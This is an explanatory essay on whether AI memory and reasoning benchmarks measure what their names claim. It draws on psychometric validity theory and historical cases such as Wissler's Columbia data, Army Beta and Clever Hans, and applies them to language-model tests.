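# Whether AI memory and reasoning tests measure memory and reasoning

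## How psychologists check what a test measures

A psychological test is a fixed set of tasks used to infer an ability or trait of the person who answers them. Schools, armies, clinics and employers have relied on such tests for about a century. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use similar tests, called benchmarks, to compare AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and answer questions in text. Many benchmarks are named after human abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

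In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) warns that people interpret a word like "reasoning" the same way for a machine's results as for a person's, and so assume the machine has the neighbouring abilities too. A high score alone doesn't justify that assumption, because the model may have seen the questions and answers in the text it learned from. Low scores can also mislead, as when a person fails a memory test because nobody explained the instructions properly. Psychologists have had to identify both kinds of misleading score, and most of their methods can be adapted to machines.

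### Constructs, scores and reliability

Psychologists can't observe memory directly, so they infer it from what people do. For example, a psychologist can read twelve words aloud and count how many a person repeats ten minutes later. The ability inferred from that count is called a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which gave the idea its standard form, defines a construct as an attribute that a researcher postulates in people and assumes to show in their test performance. Each question or task on a test is an item, and the score is a number that combines the answers, very often the share that are correct.

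Most of the evidence about tests consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it, researchers restate each person's two scores as distances above or below the group's average on each test, in units of the group's typical spread (the standard deviation). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means a straight line gives no help in predicting one score from the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so when *r* is .50, that share is a quarter.

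Reliability is the consistency of a score across repetitions, equivalent questions or scorers. Testing the same people twice and correlating the results gives one estimate of it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, is the nearest thing the field has to a rulebook. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines the term more strictly, as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and so rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". For example, a mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teachers.

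A test can be reliable and still invalid. Measuring someone's head with a tape gives nearly the same number every morning, but it would be useless as a test of memory. Real cases are less obvious. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reprints Kelley and Krey's 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive". Classmates rated one another on all four traits, and the children also took a word-association test that supposedly measured the same four. The ratings were highly reliable, with coefficients between .74 and .89. But the correlation between the ratings and the word test was only .13 for courtesy, and .12, .10 and .16 for the other three traits.

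Some of that gap is noise, because the word test was unreliable (.28 to .42) and a noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For school drive, the best of the four, that gives .16 / √(.89 × .36), or about .28, which is still very little agreement between two supposed measures of one trait. The classmates' ratings were consistent, but unless the word test was entirely to blame for the low agreement, they do not seem to have measured the four traits on the form.

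Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. Agreement between two halves of one questionnaire is mostly a matter of reliability, even when it is very high.

### Two faults a score can have

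Construct-irrelevant variance is the differences in test scores that come from something other than the construct, which is the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. Suppose a psychologist tests memory by reading a short story aloud and asking questions about it the next day. If one listener is hard of hearing and misses half the story, and another has known it since childhood, neither score reflects what the person retained overnight. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, separates irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, from irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high. His example of easiness is a reading-comprehension passage that some readers already know well.

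Reasoning tests have the same fault, but it is harder to see. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study in which scores on the Interpretation of Data Test depended on reasoning skill but also strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Two people who reasoned equally well could get different scores because one chose more cautious answers.

The other fault is construct underrepresentation, a failure to cover important parts of the construct. A test that consists only of repeating strings of digits measures retention over a few seconds. If its publisher calls it a memory test, someone who can repeat nine digits but cannot recall what happened last week will appear to have an excellent memory.

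In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that answers questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. They compare two claims based on its score: that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, and that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The first claim goes modestly beyond the evidence, though perhaps further than they allow, since Olympiad problems come from school algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The second goes much further because, in their view, human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and the contest provides little evidence of these. They conclude that the score is still useful, but that it supports narrower claims than the popular one about expert reasoning.

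Messick holds that both faults are present to some extent in every assessment, and he admits that deciding what is irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test should cover if it measures "mathematical power", the broader concept that American mathematics teachers adopted in their 1989 standards. Critics therefore need to define what a test should measure before they can show that it measures something else, and memory and reasoning often lack such a definition.

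### Five kinds of evidence

The current *Standards* date from 2014 and set out five sources of evidence about what a score means. The three sponsors, the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), are working on a successor. AERA announced the group in charge in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). NCME surveyed its members about the revision, and respondents wanted it to address AI and machine learning, as Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*. NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents the 2014 text.

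Evidence based on test content is the most straightforward kind. Someone describes the domain the test is meant to cover, and experts sort the items into its parts to find gaps. For a licensing exam, the domain is the work of the occupation. For the overnight story test, it would be whatever the publisher means by memory, and a reviewer would notice that none of the items test memory for faces, routes or appointments.

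Evidence from response processes concerns how people arrive at their answers. An example in the *Validity* chapter also applies to language models. If a test is supposed to assess mathematical reasoning, it matters whether test-takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only on those particular items. Researchers can question people about their strategies, keep successive drafts, or record eye movements and response times. They can also simply observe. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if students' errors on a mathematics test come largely from misreading the question, a low score no longer means what it seemed to mean. Researchers also need to check how scorers reach their judgments, such as whether neat handwriting influences the score they give an essay.

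This evidence isn't always necessary. The chapter allows that when the claim is only that a person can get the right answer, it doesn't matter how they get it. Similarly, a buyer who only wants correct sums has no reason to care how a machine does them. But the claim that a machine *reasons* is a claim about process, so it needs this evidence.

Internal structure is the pattern of relations among a test's items. If a test measures one thing, people who do well on some items should tend to do well on the others; if it measures two, the items should fall into two clusters. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may even lower validity, and that it supports an interpretation only when the theory of the trait calls for it. Answers to ten questions about the same paragraph will be highly correlated because anyone who misread the paragraph gets all ten wrong. Researchers also look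 for single items on which groups of similar overall ability perform differently, since such an item may depend on something that only one of the groups has learned.

The longest part of the chapter covers relations to other variables. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of different ones. A multiple-choice test of reading comprehension should correlate more strongly with essay answers about similar passages than with a test of logical reasoning. Correlations can sometimes set rough limits on how much of a score the construct could account for. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least .40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the same test correlates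 .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires invention, .60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which would then be between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, and the lower limit is uncertain because the test and the laboratory problem might overlap in some irrelevant way.

Psychologists can also check a test by experiment. If people can prepare for the test, one experiment is to coach pupils for it and see whether their schoolwork improves along with their scores. If both improve, the test has picked up a real change in the pupils, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Cronbach and Meehl take this argument from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen.

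Consequences are the fifth source and the most disputed. The *Validity* chapter says that if an employment test leads a firm to hire fewer people from one group, that fact alone does not count against the interpretation of the scores. It counts if the cause is one of the two faults, such as using a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy. Otherwise, the unequal result may be a good policy reason to stop using the test.

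According to the chapter, not every test needs all five, but each proposition on which an interpretation rests needs its own support, and strong evidence for one does not support the others. A benchmark can predict usefulness at work very well without showing whether the models that do well on it have better memories.

### Three accounts of what validity is

Behind the list lies a disagreement about what all this evidence is evidence *of*.

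For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of interlocking laws that connect constructs with one another, constructs with things people can observe, and observable things among themselves. A construct is scientifically admissible only if some of its laws involve observables. Psychologists validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether the scores fit them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation could mean that X measures proneness to anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. But X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety disorders score highest on it. It has almost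 no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which a measure of ambition should be related to. These results fit the anxiety interpretation and are grounds for rejecting the ambition one.

When a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the test, the other measure, or the theory of the construct, and the network can't be used to tell which. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, and add that a construct can be adopted but never proved correct. They also note that the method works only among people who share roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether machines reason often mean different things by "reasoning" in the same way.

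The network can also justify trusting a measure over the standard first used to check it. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of warmth, but later trusted the thermometer over the feeling because its readings fitted into many more regularities. By the same account, Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because it agreed with teachers' judgments, but by the 1950s a psychologist would trust a child's high score even when three teachers called the child stupid.

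Psychologists cite these methods far more often than they use them. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have ever followed the 1955 advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, shifted the focus from the construct to the inferences people draw from test scores. He defined validity, in 1989 and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on those scores. His earlier *Validity* (1987) crosses two grounds for justifying a test (evidence and consequences) with two functions of testing (interpretation and use), and treats the four combinations as facets of one validity rather than separate types.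 Messick considers consequences part of a score's meaning, which is a broader view than the one in the *Standards*.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. The tester writes out the whole argument from answers to conclusion, states each assumption, and then looks for the weakest step. For example, a school might use a mathematics test to admit pupils to an advanced course. The argument for doing so assumes, among other things, that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers those skills, that another set of similar items would have given much the same result, that writing ability does not distort the scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. If any one of these assumptions is false, the argument fails. This approach is attractive because it shows exactly which study to run next. Its critics, as Freiesleben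 summarises them, object that validity becomes so broad that it is hard to tell where anyone establishes it, and that a careful argument about uses can leave the construct itself unclear. Kane concedes part of this, saying that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need the support of a network of the 1955 kind.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that both approaches overcomplicate matters. On their account a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations with other attributes are beside the point, and validation research should study the process that carries the effect from attribute to score. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase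 with age, but no amount of reading practice will lengthen a foot. (A good network would catch this too, by comparing children of the same age. The causal account makes it the first question.)

The difficulty is showing that the ability exists. Psychologists still argue over whether broad abilities are real attributes of people or convenient summaries. Showing that an ability is real is even harder with language models, which is one reason Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account for them. The choice of account still makes a practical difference. Someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl will begin by giving the test-takers several other tests. Someone who follows Kane will begin by writing out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion. Someone who follows Borsboom and colleagues will want to change the ability itself, leave everything else alone and see whether the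 score changes. Where this can be done, it seems to give the most direct evidence for claims about process.

### Several traits, several methods

Every test score depends on both what is being measured and how it is measured, and researchers can't separate the two effects with a single test. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

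In the invented example below, a group of adults takes a memory test and a reasoning test, each in two forms. They type their answers with a time limit in one form and answer aloud to an examiner with no time limit in the other. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between measures of the same ability by different methods.

| | Memory, typed | Reasoning, typed | Memory, spoken | Reasoning, spoken |
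|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, typed | (.88) | | | |
| Reasoning, typed | .58 | (.90) | | |
| Memory, spoken | **.30** | .28 | (.85) | |
| Reasoning, spoken | .34 | **.66** | .40 | (.87) |

Campbell and Fiske first require the figures in bold to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. The .66 for reasoning meets this requirement, but it is doubtful that the .30 for memory does. Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither ability nor method, here .34 and .28. They report that published tests often fail this requirement, though it seems easy to meet. Reasoning passes, but memory fails because typed memory correlates more strongly with spoken reasoning (.34) than with spoken memory (.30). A stricter requirement is that two measures of one ability should correlate more strongly than measures of different abilities that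 share a method. Reasoning passes again, with .66 against .58 and .40, and memory fails badly with .30. The last requirement, that the abilities relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, is useful only when there are at least three abilities.

All four tests in the table are reliable. The problem with the typed memory test is probably the typing and the time limit. It correlates .58 with the typed reasoning test but only .34 with the spoken reasoning test, and the difference suggests how much the shared method contributes. A researcher who had only the two typed tests would see the .58 and might conclude that memory and reasoning are closely related.

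Something similar happened in a study that Burwen and Campbell published in 1957. In interviews, attitudes to one's father correlated .64 with attitudes to one's boss. But the study also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −.10. The .64 is therefore weaker evidence for a general attitude to authority than it looks. The ratings by Kelley's classmates, from the earlier example, show the same pattern, with ratings of *different* traits correlating between .63 and .78, nearly as high as the reliabilities. The classmates may well have been rating how much they liked each child when they rated all four traits.

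A memory test was also among the failures. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike to compare memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each tested with social and with abstract content. The two vocabulary tests correlated .47 and the two comprehension tests .48, higher than most of the correlations used for comparison. The two memory tests, one on names and faces and one on learning new material, correlated .31. The learning test correlated at least as strongly with every comprehension and vocabulary test as with the other memory test, including .35 with the social vocabulary test. The names-and-faces test correlated slightly more strongly with the learning test (.31) than with any other test (.30 at most).

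As its inventors acknowledge, the table can show that one measure isolates a trait better than another, but it seldom gives an absolute figure for how well. This is because two methods of measurement are rarely independent of each other. If both depend on reading, for example, all the correlations between them rise.

### What "memory" and "reasoning" refer to

In psychology, "memory" covers several abilities. Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate information briefly during a task, such as repeating a telephone number backwards. Long-term memory includes general knowledge, memories of particular events, and learned skills. A person can lose one of these and keep another. Some people with amnesia, for example, keep their vocabulary and knowledge of geography but cannot say what they did that morning. A score on one kind of memory test is therefore weak evidence about other kinds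 of memory.

Many psychologists classify reasoning using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme, which Freiesleben describes as widely regarded as the best-supported framework in the measurement of mental abilities. It has three levels, which psychologists derived through factor analysis, a way of inferring unobserved variables from correlations. The lowest level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning a series of moves. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top level is a single general factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one capability to do well on the rest. Because reasoning is broader than any single task in this scheme, a benchmark that consists only of number sequences measures sequence continuation, and calling it a reasoning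 test requires further evidence.

When people ask whether a machine can reason, they usually mean fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems without relying on learned answers. Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on what the test-taker has seen before, so the same puzzle can test reasoning in one test-taker and recall in another.

The first thing to establish about a language model's memory is where the information is. The model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from the text so far, and the information it uses can come from three places. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold whatever it retains from its training data. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once while producing an answer, including the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and the conversation so far.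 A memory system is separate software that stores information outside the model and puts parts of it back into the context window when they seem relevant.

A model can get the name of a dog from several places. If the question is what Odysseus called his dog, the model can answer "Argos" from its weights, since the *Odyssey* and many summaries of it are in the training data. If the user has just pasted in a letter about a dog called Biscuit, the answer is in the context window. If the user mentioned Biscuit in a different conversation in March, the model can answer only if a memory system saved the name, retrieved it and inserted it into the context, and the model then used it. Three "memory tests" could therefore each use a question about a dog's name and otherwise have almost nothing in common. A test of one source can also be answered from another. A tester who pastes in the whole *Odyssey*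 and asks about the dog, hoping to measure how well a model uses a long text, may get the answer from the weights, which is the same problem as in Messick's well-known example of the reading passage.

None of the three places matches a human kind of memory very well. The context window is more like an open book on a desk than like working memory, to which people often compare it. Its size is only the amount of text that fits, and the text stays there word for word. The window's length does not measure how much a model can keep track of *while working on* that text.

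Both kinds of test are complicated by the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each word of it joins the context window, so the model can work out part of a problem, write down the result and use it in the next step. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two to get 408. The chain of thought works like scratch paper, and its effect on a score depends on the construct. Most examiners would allow scratch paper in a test of reasoning, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of working memory.

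Asking people to think aloud is among the simplest probes that Messick recommends for studying response processes, and a model that writes out a chain of thought does this unprompted. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A model that has 17 × 24 = 408 stored in its weights can still write out working for it. To test whether the answer depends on the working, a researcher can alter one line, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

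## Early mental tests at Columbia and in the US Army

In the 1890s James McKeen Cattell, a psychologist at Columbia University in New York, tried to measure ability by testing the mind's simplest operations. If some people are quick and accurate in everything they do, the difference should show in how fast they press a key. Each year he and his colleagues tested sixty to seventy freshmen for about 45 minutes each. A student squeezed a spring gauge, matched a musical note, reacted to a sound, crossed out every A on a sheet of 500 capital letters and named a hundred coloured squares. For the memory tests, he wrote down strings of eight digits, retold a passage of 100 words and, at the end of the session, redrew a line he had seen at the start.

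### Wissler's correlations

Cattell had collected scores for several years before anyone properly compared them with the students' college work. Clark Wissler did so for some 250 freshmen in his doctoral thesis, *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests* (1901). The number of students varies by test because not every student had a score on every one.

| Measure | Correlation with average grade | Students |
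|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | −.02 | 227 |
| Crossing out As | −.09 | 242 |
| Speed of word association | .08 | 160 |
| Naming colours | .02 | 112 |
| Retelling a passage | .19 | 86 |
| Digits heard, in the right position | .16 | 121 |
| Gymnasium grade | .53 | 119 |

Grades in different subjects agreed much better, with correlations of .75 between Latin and Greek and .58 between Latin and mathematics. The gymnasium grade mostly reflected attendance, so turning up for exercise predicted a student's marks far better than any of Cattell's mental tests did. (It also suggests that the marks depended partly on diligence.)

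Scores on the different tests did not agree with one another either. Reaction time and speed at crossing out the letter A were both supposed to measure quickness, but they correlated at −.05. Memory for digits heard correlated at .39 with memory for digits seen but at only .04 with retelling the passage, and retelling the passage correlated at −.07 with redrawing the line. All four tasks were called memory tests, but these correlations gave little sign that they measured one ability.

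Wissler concluded that the tests revealed nothing about college students' general worth and even cast doubt on the existence of general ability. He still wanted psychologists to do more testing, but there was no obvious reason to keep timing students' reactions if the times predicted neither their grades nor their other scores. Historians usually credit the study with ending this line of testing, and psychologists soon turned to Alfred Binet's 1905 scale, whose tasks were more complex and closer to schoolwork.

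### Why a real correlation can look like zero

Many of the scores came from a single trial. Wissler thought most of the timed tests were precise enough to reveal any strong correlation, but his own figures show how much a student's performance varied from one trial to the next. The first reaction time correlated only .31 with the fifth, and the fourth correlated .55 with the fifth.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman blamed the low correlations chiefly on how Columbia ran the sessions. The examiners gave 22 tests to three students at a time, and in spare moments had to write down the shape of each student's nose and the colour of his eyes. Earlier studies had contradicted each other. According to Spearman, J. Gilbert found in 1893 that brighter children reacted faster, but Binet later found no such connection.

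Spearman had a correction for this problem, the one applied to the "school drive" ratings in the previous section. Random errors widen the spread of scores on both tests without making the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the correlation shrinks. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of .20 between tests with reliabilities of .50 and .60 becomes .20 / √.30, or about .37. When Spearman used the method on data from 24 village schoolchildren, the average correlation between their sensory discrimination and their rated intelligence rose from .38 to .60. However, he had repeat measurements for only one of the ratings and assumed that everything else was about as unreliable. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed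 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. With the same two reliabilities, an observed correlation of .60 would be corrected to 1.10.

The students were also too alike. Wissler noted that Columbia's entrance examinations had produced a homogeneous group, which he considered a strength of the study because mixing different populations can distort a correlation. But Spearman recognised that selecting the most able students reduces every correlation that involves ability.

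To see why, suppose that grades rise with ability along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every level. A college that admits only able students keeps a short piece of the line and all of the scatter, so the scatter makes up more of the variation that remains. Let *r* be the correlation in the whole population, and let *u* be the standard deviation of ability among the students admitted, divided by the standard deviation in the population. Then

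restricted *r* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* is .50 and selection halves the spread of ability, the result is .25 / √.8125, or about .28.

These two effects compound. The correlation for retelling the passage was .19. If the test had a reliability of .50 and the grades .80, and Columbia students had half the general population's spread of ability (these three figures are invented), correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation to .30, and then correcting for the restricted range would raise it to about .53. That would be a very good result for one short passage.

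The same corrections change the correlation for reaction time from −.02 to only −.06. Neither correction can change a correlation near zero by much, and the reaction times were averages of three to five trials, so they were steadier than single measurements. A narrow range can't fully explain the low correlation, because grades in Latin and Greek correlated .75 within the same selected group. The study therefore seems to be fairly good evidence that reaction time was of little use for predicting grades at Columbia. It is much weaker evidence about memory, where chance could have moved the .19 correlation by about .2 in either direction with only 86 students.

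### Army Alpha and Army Beta

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, psychologists under Robert Yerkes began testing recruits, and by early 1919 they had tested about 1.7 million men. Those who read English well took a written test, Army Alpha. The others took Army Beta, for which examiners mostly mimed the instructions. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that 483,469 men took Beta.

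Beta had seven parts, each with a limit of three minutes or less. The men traced mazes, counted cubes in drawings, continued patterns of Xs and Os, replaced digits with symbols, compared long numbers, drew in the missing part of a picture and fitted shapes into a square. Some items in both Alpha and Beta depended on familiarity with American life. One Alpha question asked whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. Beta's incomplete pictures included a tennis court without a net and a phonograph without its horn.

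In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made Beta a famous example of a bad test. He argued that its pictures were culturally biased, that frightened men took it in a rush without understanding the instructions, and that it could not have measured intelligence. Warne and colleagues checked these claims against the army's own reports and gave the test to 205 students in Utah. They say they registered their analyses in advance because they started with a low opinion of the book.

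They defend the pictures by saying that many illiterate recruits came from the countryside and would have noticed that a pig had no tail. That seems right about the pig, but they don't defend the tennis net or the phonograph in the same way.

The time limits were short. When Gould gave Beta to his own students at Harvard, most of them could not finish three of the seven parts, and on two of those they couldn't write fast enough. Warne and colleagues reply that the army psychologists had shortened the limits on purpose, because in trials with more time the test was too easy and literate men scored higher on Beta than on Alpha. A test can rank people well without letting anyone finish. But when finishing depends on writing speed, a time limit is harder on someone who has never used a pencil, and one examiner remembered many such men.

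The dispute over zero scores matters more, because a man who scores zero may not have understood the task. Language models can also misunderstand a memory test's instructions, as happens with the n-back task. Gould thought that many men scored zero because they misunderstood the task. Warne and colleagues found in the army's published charts that zeros ranged from 0.6% of scores on picture completion to 9.7% on fitting shapes into a square, averaging about 5%. However, those charts cover only men who were literate enough to take Alpha as well, and the army did not publish the figures for a more representative group. The total scores are better evidence. Only 4% of Beta examinees scored below 10 out of 118, so most men must have understood at least some of the parts. The army psychologists knew that a zero was ambiguous and meant to examine the lowest scorers individually, but they did not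 have enough staff to see them all.

Language was probably less of a barrier than Gould supposed, at least for men with some schooling. Foreign-born white recruits scored slightly higher than US-born ones among those who had left school after the fourth grade, and 1.9 points lower among those who had reached the eighth. The army did not report this comparison for men with less than four years of school, who would have been the most likely to struggle.

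Warne and colleagues think Beta measured intelligence. Recruits' Beta scores correlated .81 with their Alpha scores and .73 with scores on the Stanford–Binet, the leading individual intelligence test of the time. Among the Utah students, Beta correlated .38 with self-reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test. Beta's reliability in that group was only .49, so by Spearman's formula the correlation would be at least .54 without measurement error. Warne and colleagues also tested the complaint that written numbers had confused the men. If the complaint were right, the parts with numbers should have depended on a separate ability, but in the wartime data the two supposed abilities correlated .975, so they were practically the same.

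This is strong evidence that the parts of Beta had something in common, but weaker evidence about what that was. Being used to pencils, time limits and puzzles on paper would help a man on all seven parts, on Alpha and on the Stanford–Binet, so it too would produce a single factor. Beta scores also correlated about .55 with years of schooling, as we would expect if the test measured intelligence, experience of school or (most likely) both. Convergent evidence can't separate these explanations when all the measures share a method.

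The army's best-known conclusion was that the average white recruit had a mental age of about 13, meaning that he scored about as well as an average 13-year-old. None of these correlations can test that conclusion, because a correlation stays the same if everyone's score drops by ten points. Beta could have ranked recruits very well even if the claim about their average was wrong. Many readers took the figure to mean that the typical American had the mind of a child, because the Stanford–Binet set the normal adult level at 16. But that level came from a small and unrepresentative group of adults. The journalist Walter Lippmann objected in 1922 that the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult, and that if a huge sample of men fell below the standard, the standard was most likely at fault.

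### AI models near the top of the scale

Tests of AI models can have both of the problems that affected Cattell's. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a single answer would be right, and how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row.

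| Model | One answer right (%) | All 16 answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 ± 1.6 | 83.4 ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 6.4 |

On single answers, the five best models are within 2.2 points of one another, and the margins of error are about 1.6 points either way. The order could easily change with a different set of equally easy questions. (All the models answered the same questions, so comparing two of them question by question would be somewhat more precise than the margins suggest.)

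Such a narrow range also makes the scores nearly useless for studying what the test measures. The standard deviation of the single-answer scores is about 8 points across all 18 models and 0.8 among the top five, so *u* is about 0.1. If another test correlated .80 with this one across the 18 models, the formula would give a correlation of about .13 among the top five. This estimate is rough, because scatter doesn't stay constant near a ceiling, but a researcher who looked only at the leading models could easily conclude, as Wissler did, that two tests were unrelated.

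Requiring all 16 answers to be right lowers the top five models' average from about 97% to 85.8% and spreads their scores out. The margins also grow, but first place is now clearly separate from fifth, though the models in between still overlap.

The stricter score also shows that the models' errors cluster on particular questions. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is much higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, gets 97.8% of single answers right and gives four correct answers in a row to 97.5% of the questions, so when it fails a question it nearly always fails it again. A psychologist would call that reliable, but Kelly and colleagues use the word only for answers that are consistently correct.

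Failing one question poorly predicts whether a model will fail the others in its family. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on a single question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question but few on the other three, although human checkers had confirmed that all four had the same logic. The models may be sensitive to a detail that people ignore, or the four questions may be less equivalent than they look.

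These percentages don't show how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The 85.8% also has no comparable human score. Four people attempted each original question once and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test, but they weren't asked to answer all four versions four times. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right about one time in five.

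## Right answers by an unintended route, from Clever Hans to the ARC puzzles

Cattell's tests and Army Beta raised the worry that low scores might not mean low ability. High scores can mislead too, when a test-taker finds another way to the right answers. Psychology's best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds to a Berlin courtyard in 1904. His owner, the retired schoolmaster Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him much as he would have taught a child. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping a forefoot. That September a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. It was right about that, since von Osten sincerely believed in the horse's abilities.

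### Pfungst's experiments

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments he ran with Stumpf's help. If Hans could think, he should be able to answer even when nobody present knew the answer. So Pfungst held up cards with numerals that only the horse could see, and asked him to tap the number. He alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, so that a tired or nervous horse would do badly on both.

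| Task | Correct when the questioner didn't know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a given word in a row of placards | 0% of 12 | 100% of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For the addition problems, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. In a memory test, someone told Hans a number or a day of the week, and a questioner who had been out of earshot then asked him for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right, and one of those was the number 3, which he tapped so often that it made up a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst. He got 4 of 14 calendar dates right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four.

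Hans was evidently getting help from people, and the next step was to find out through which sense. Pfungst fitted large blinkers and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Then he stepped into view and asked the same question again, with the blinkers still on. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. The second figure rules out the possibility that the blinkers simply upset him. (In another 11 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, because he strained so hard to look.)

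An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how easily this kind of experiment can go wrong. In 39 of those 108 trials, it was unclear whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see. Combined with the 25 trials in which he actually couldn't, they give a success rate of about 53%, and anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that Hans could often answer correctly without seeing the questioner.

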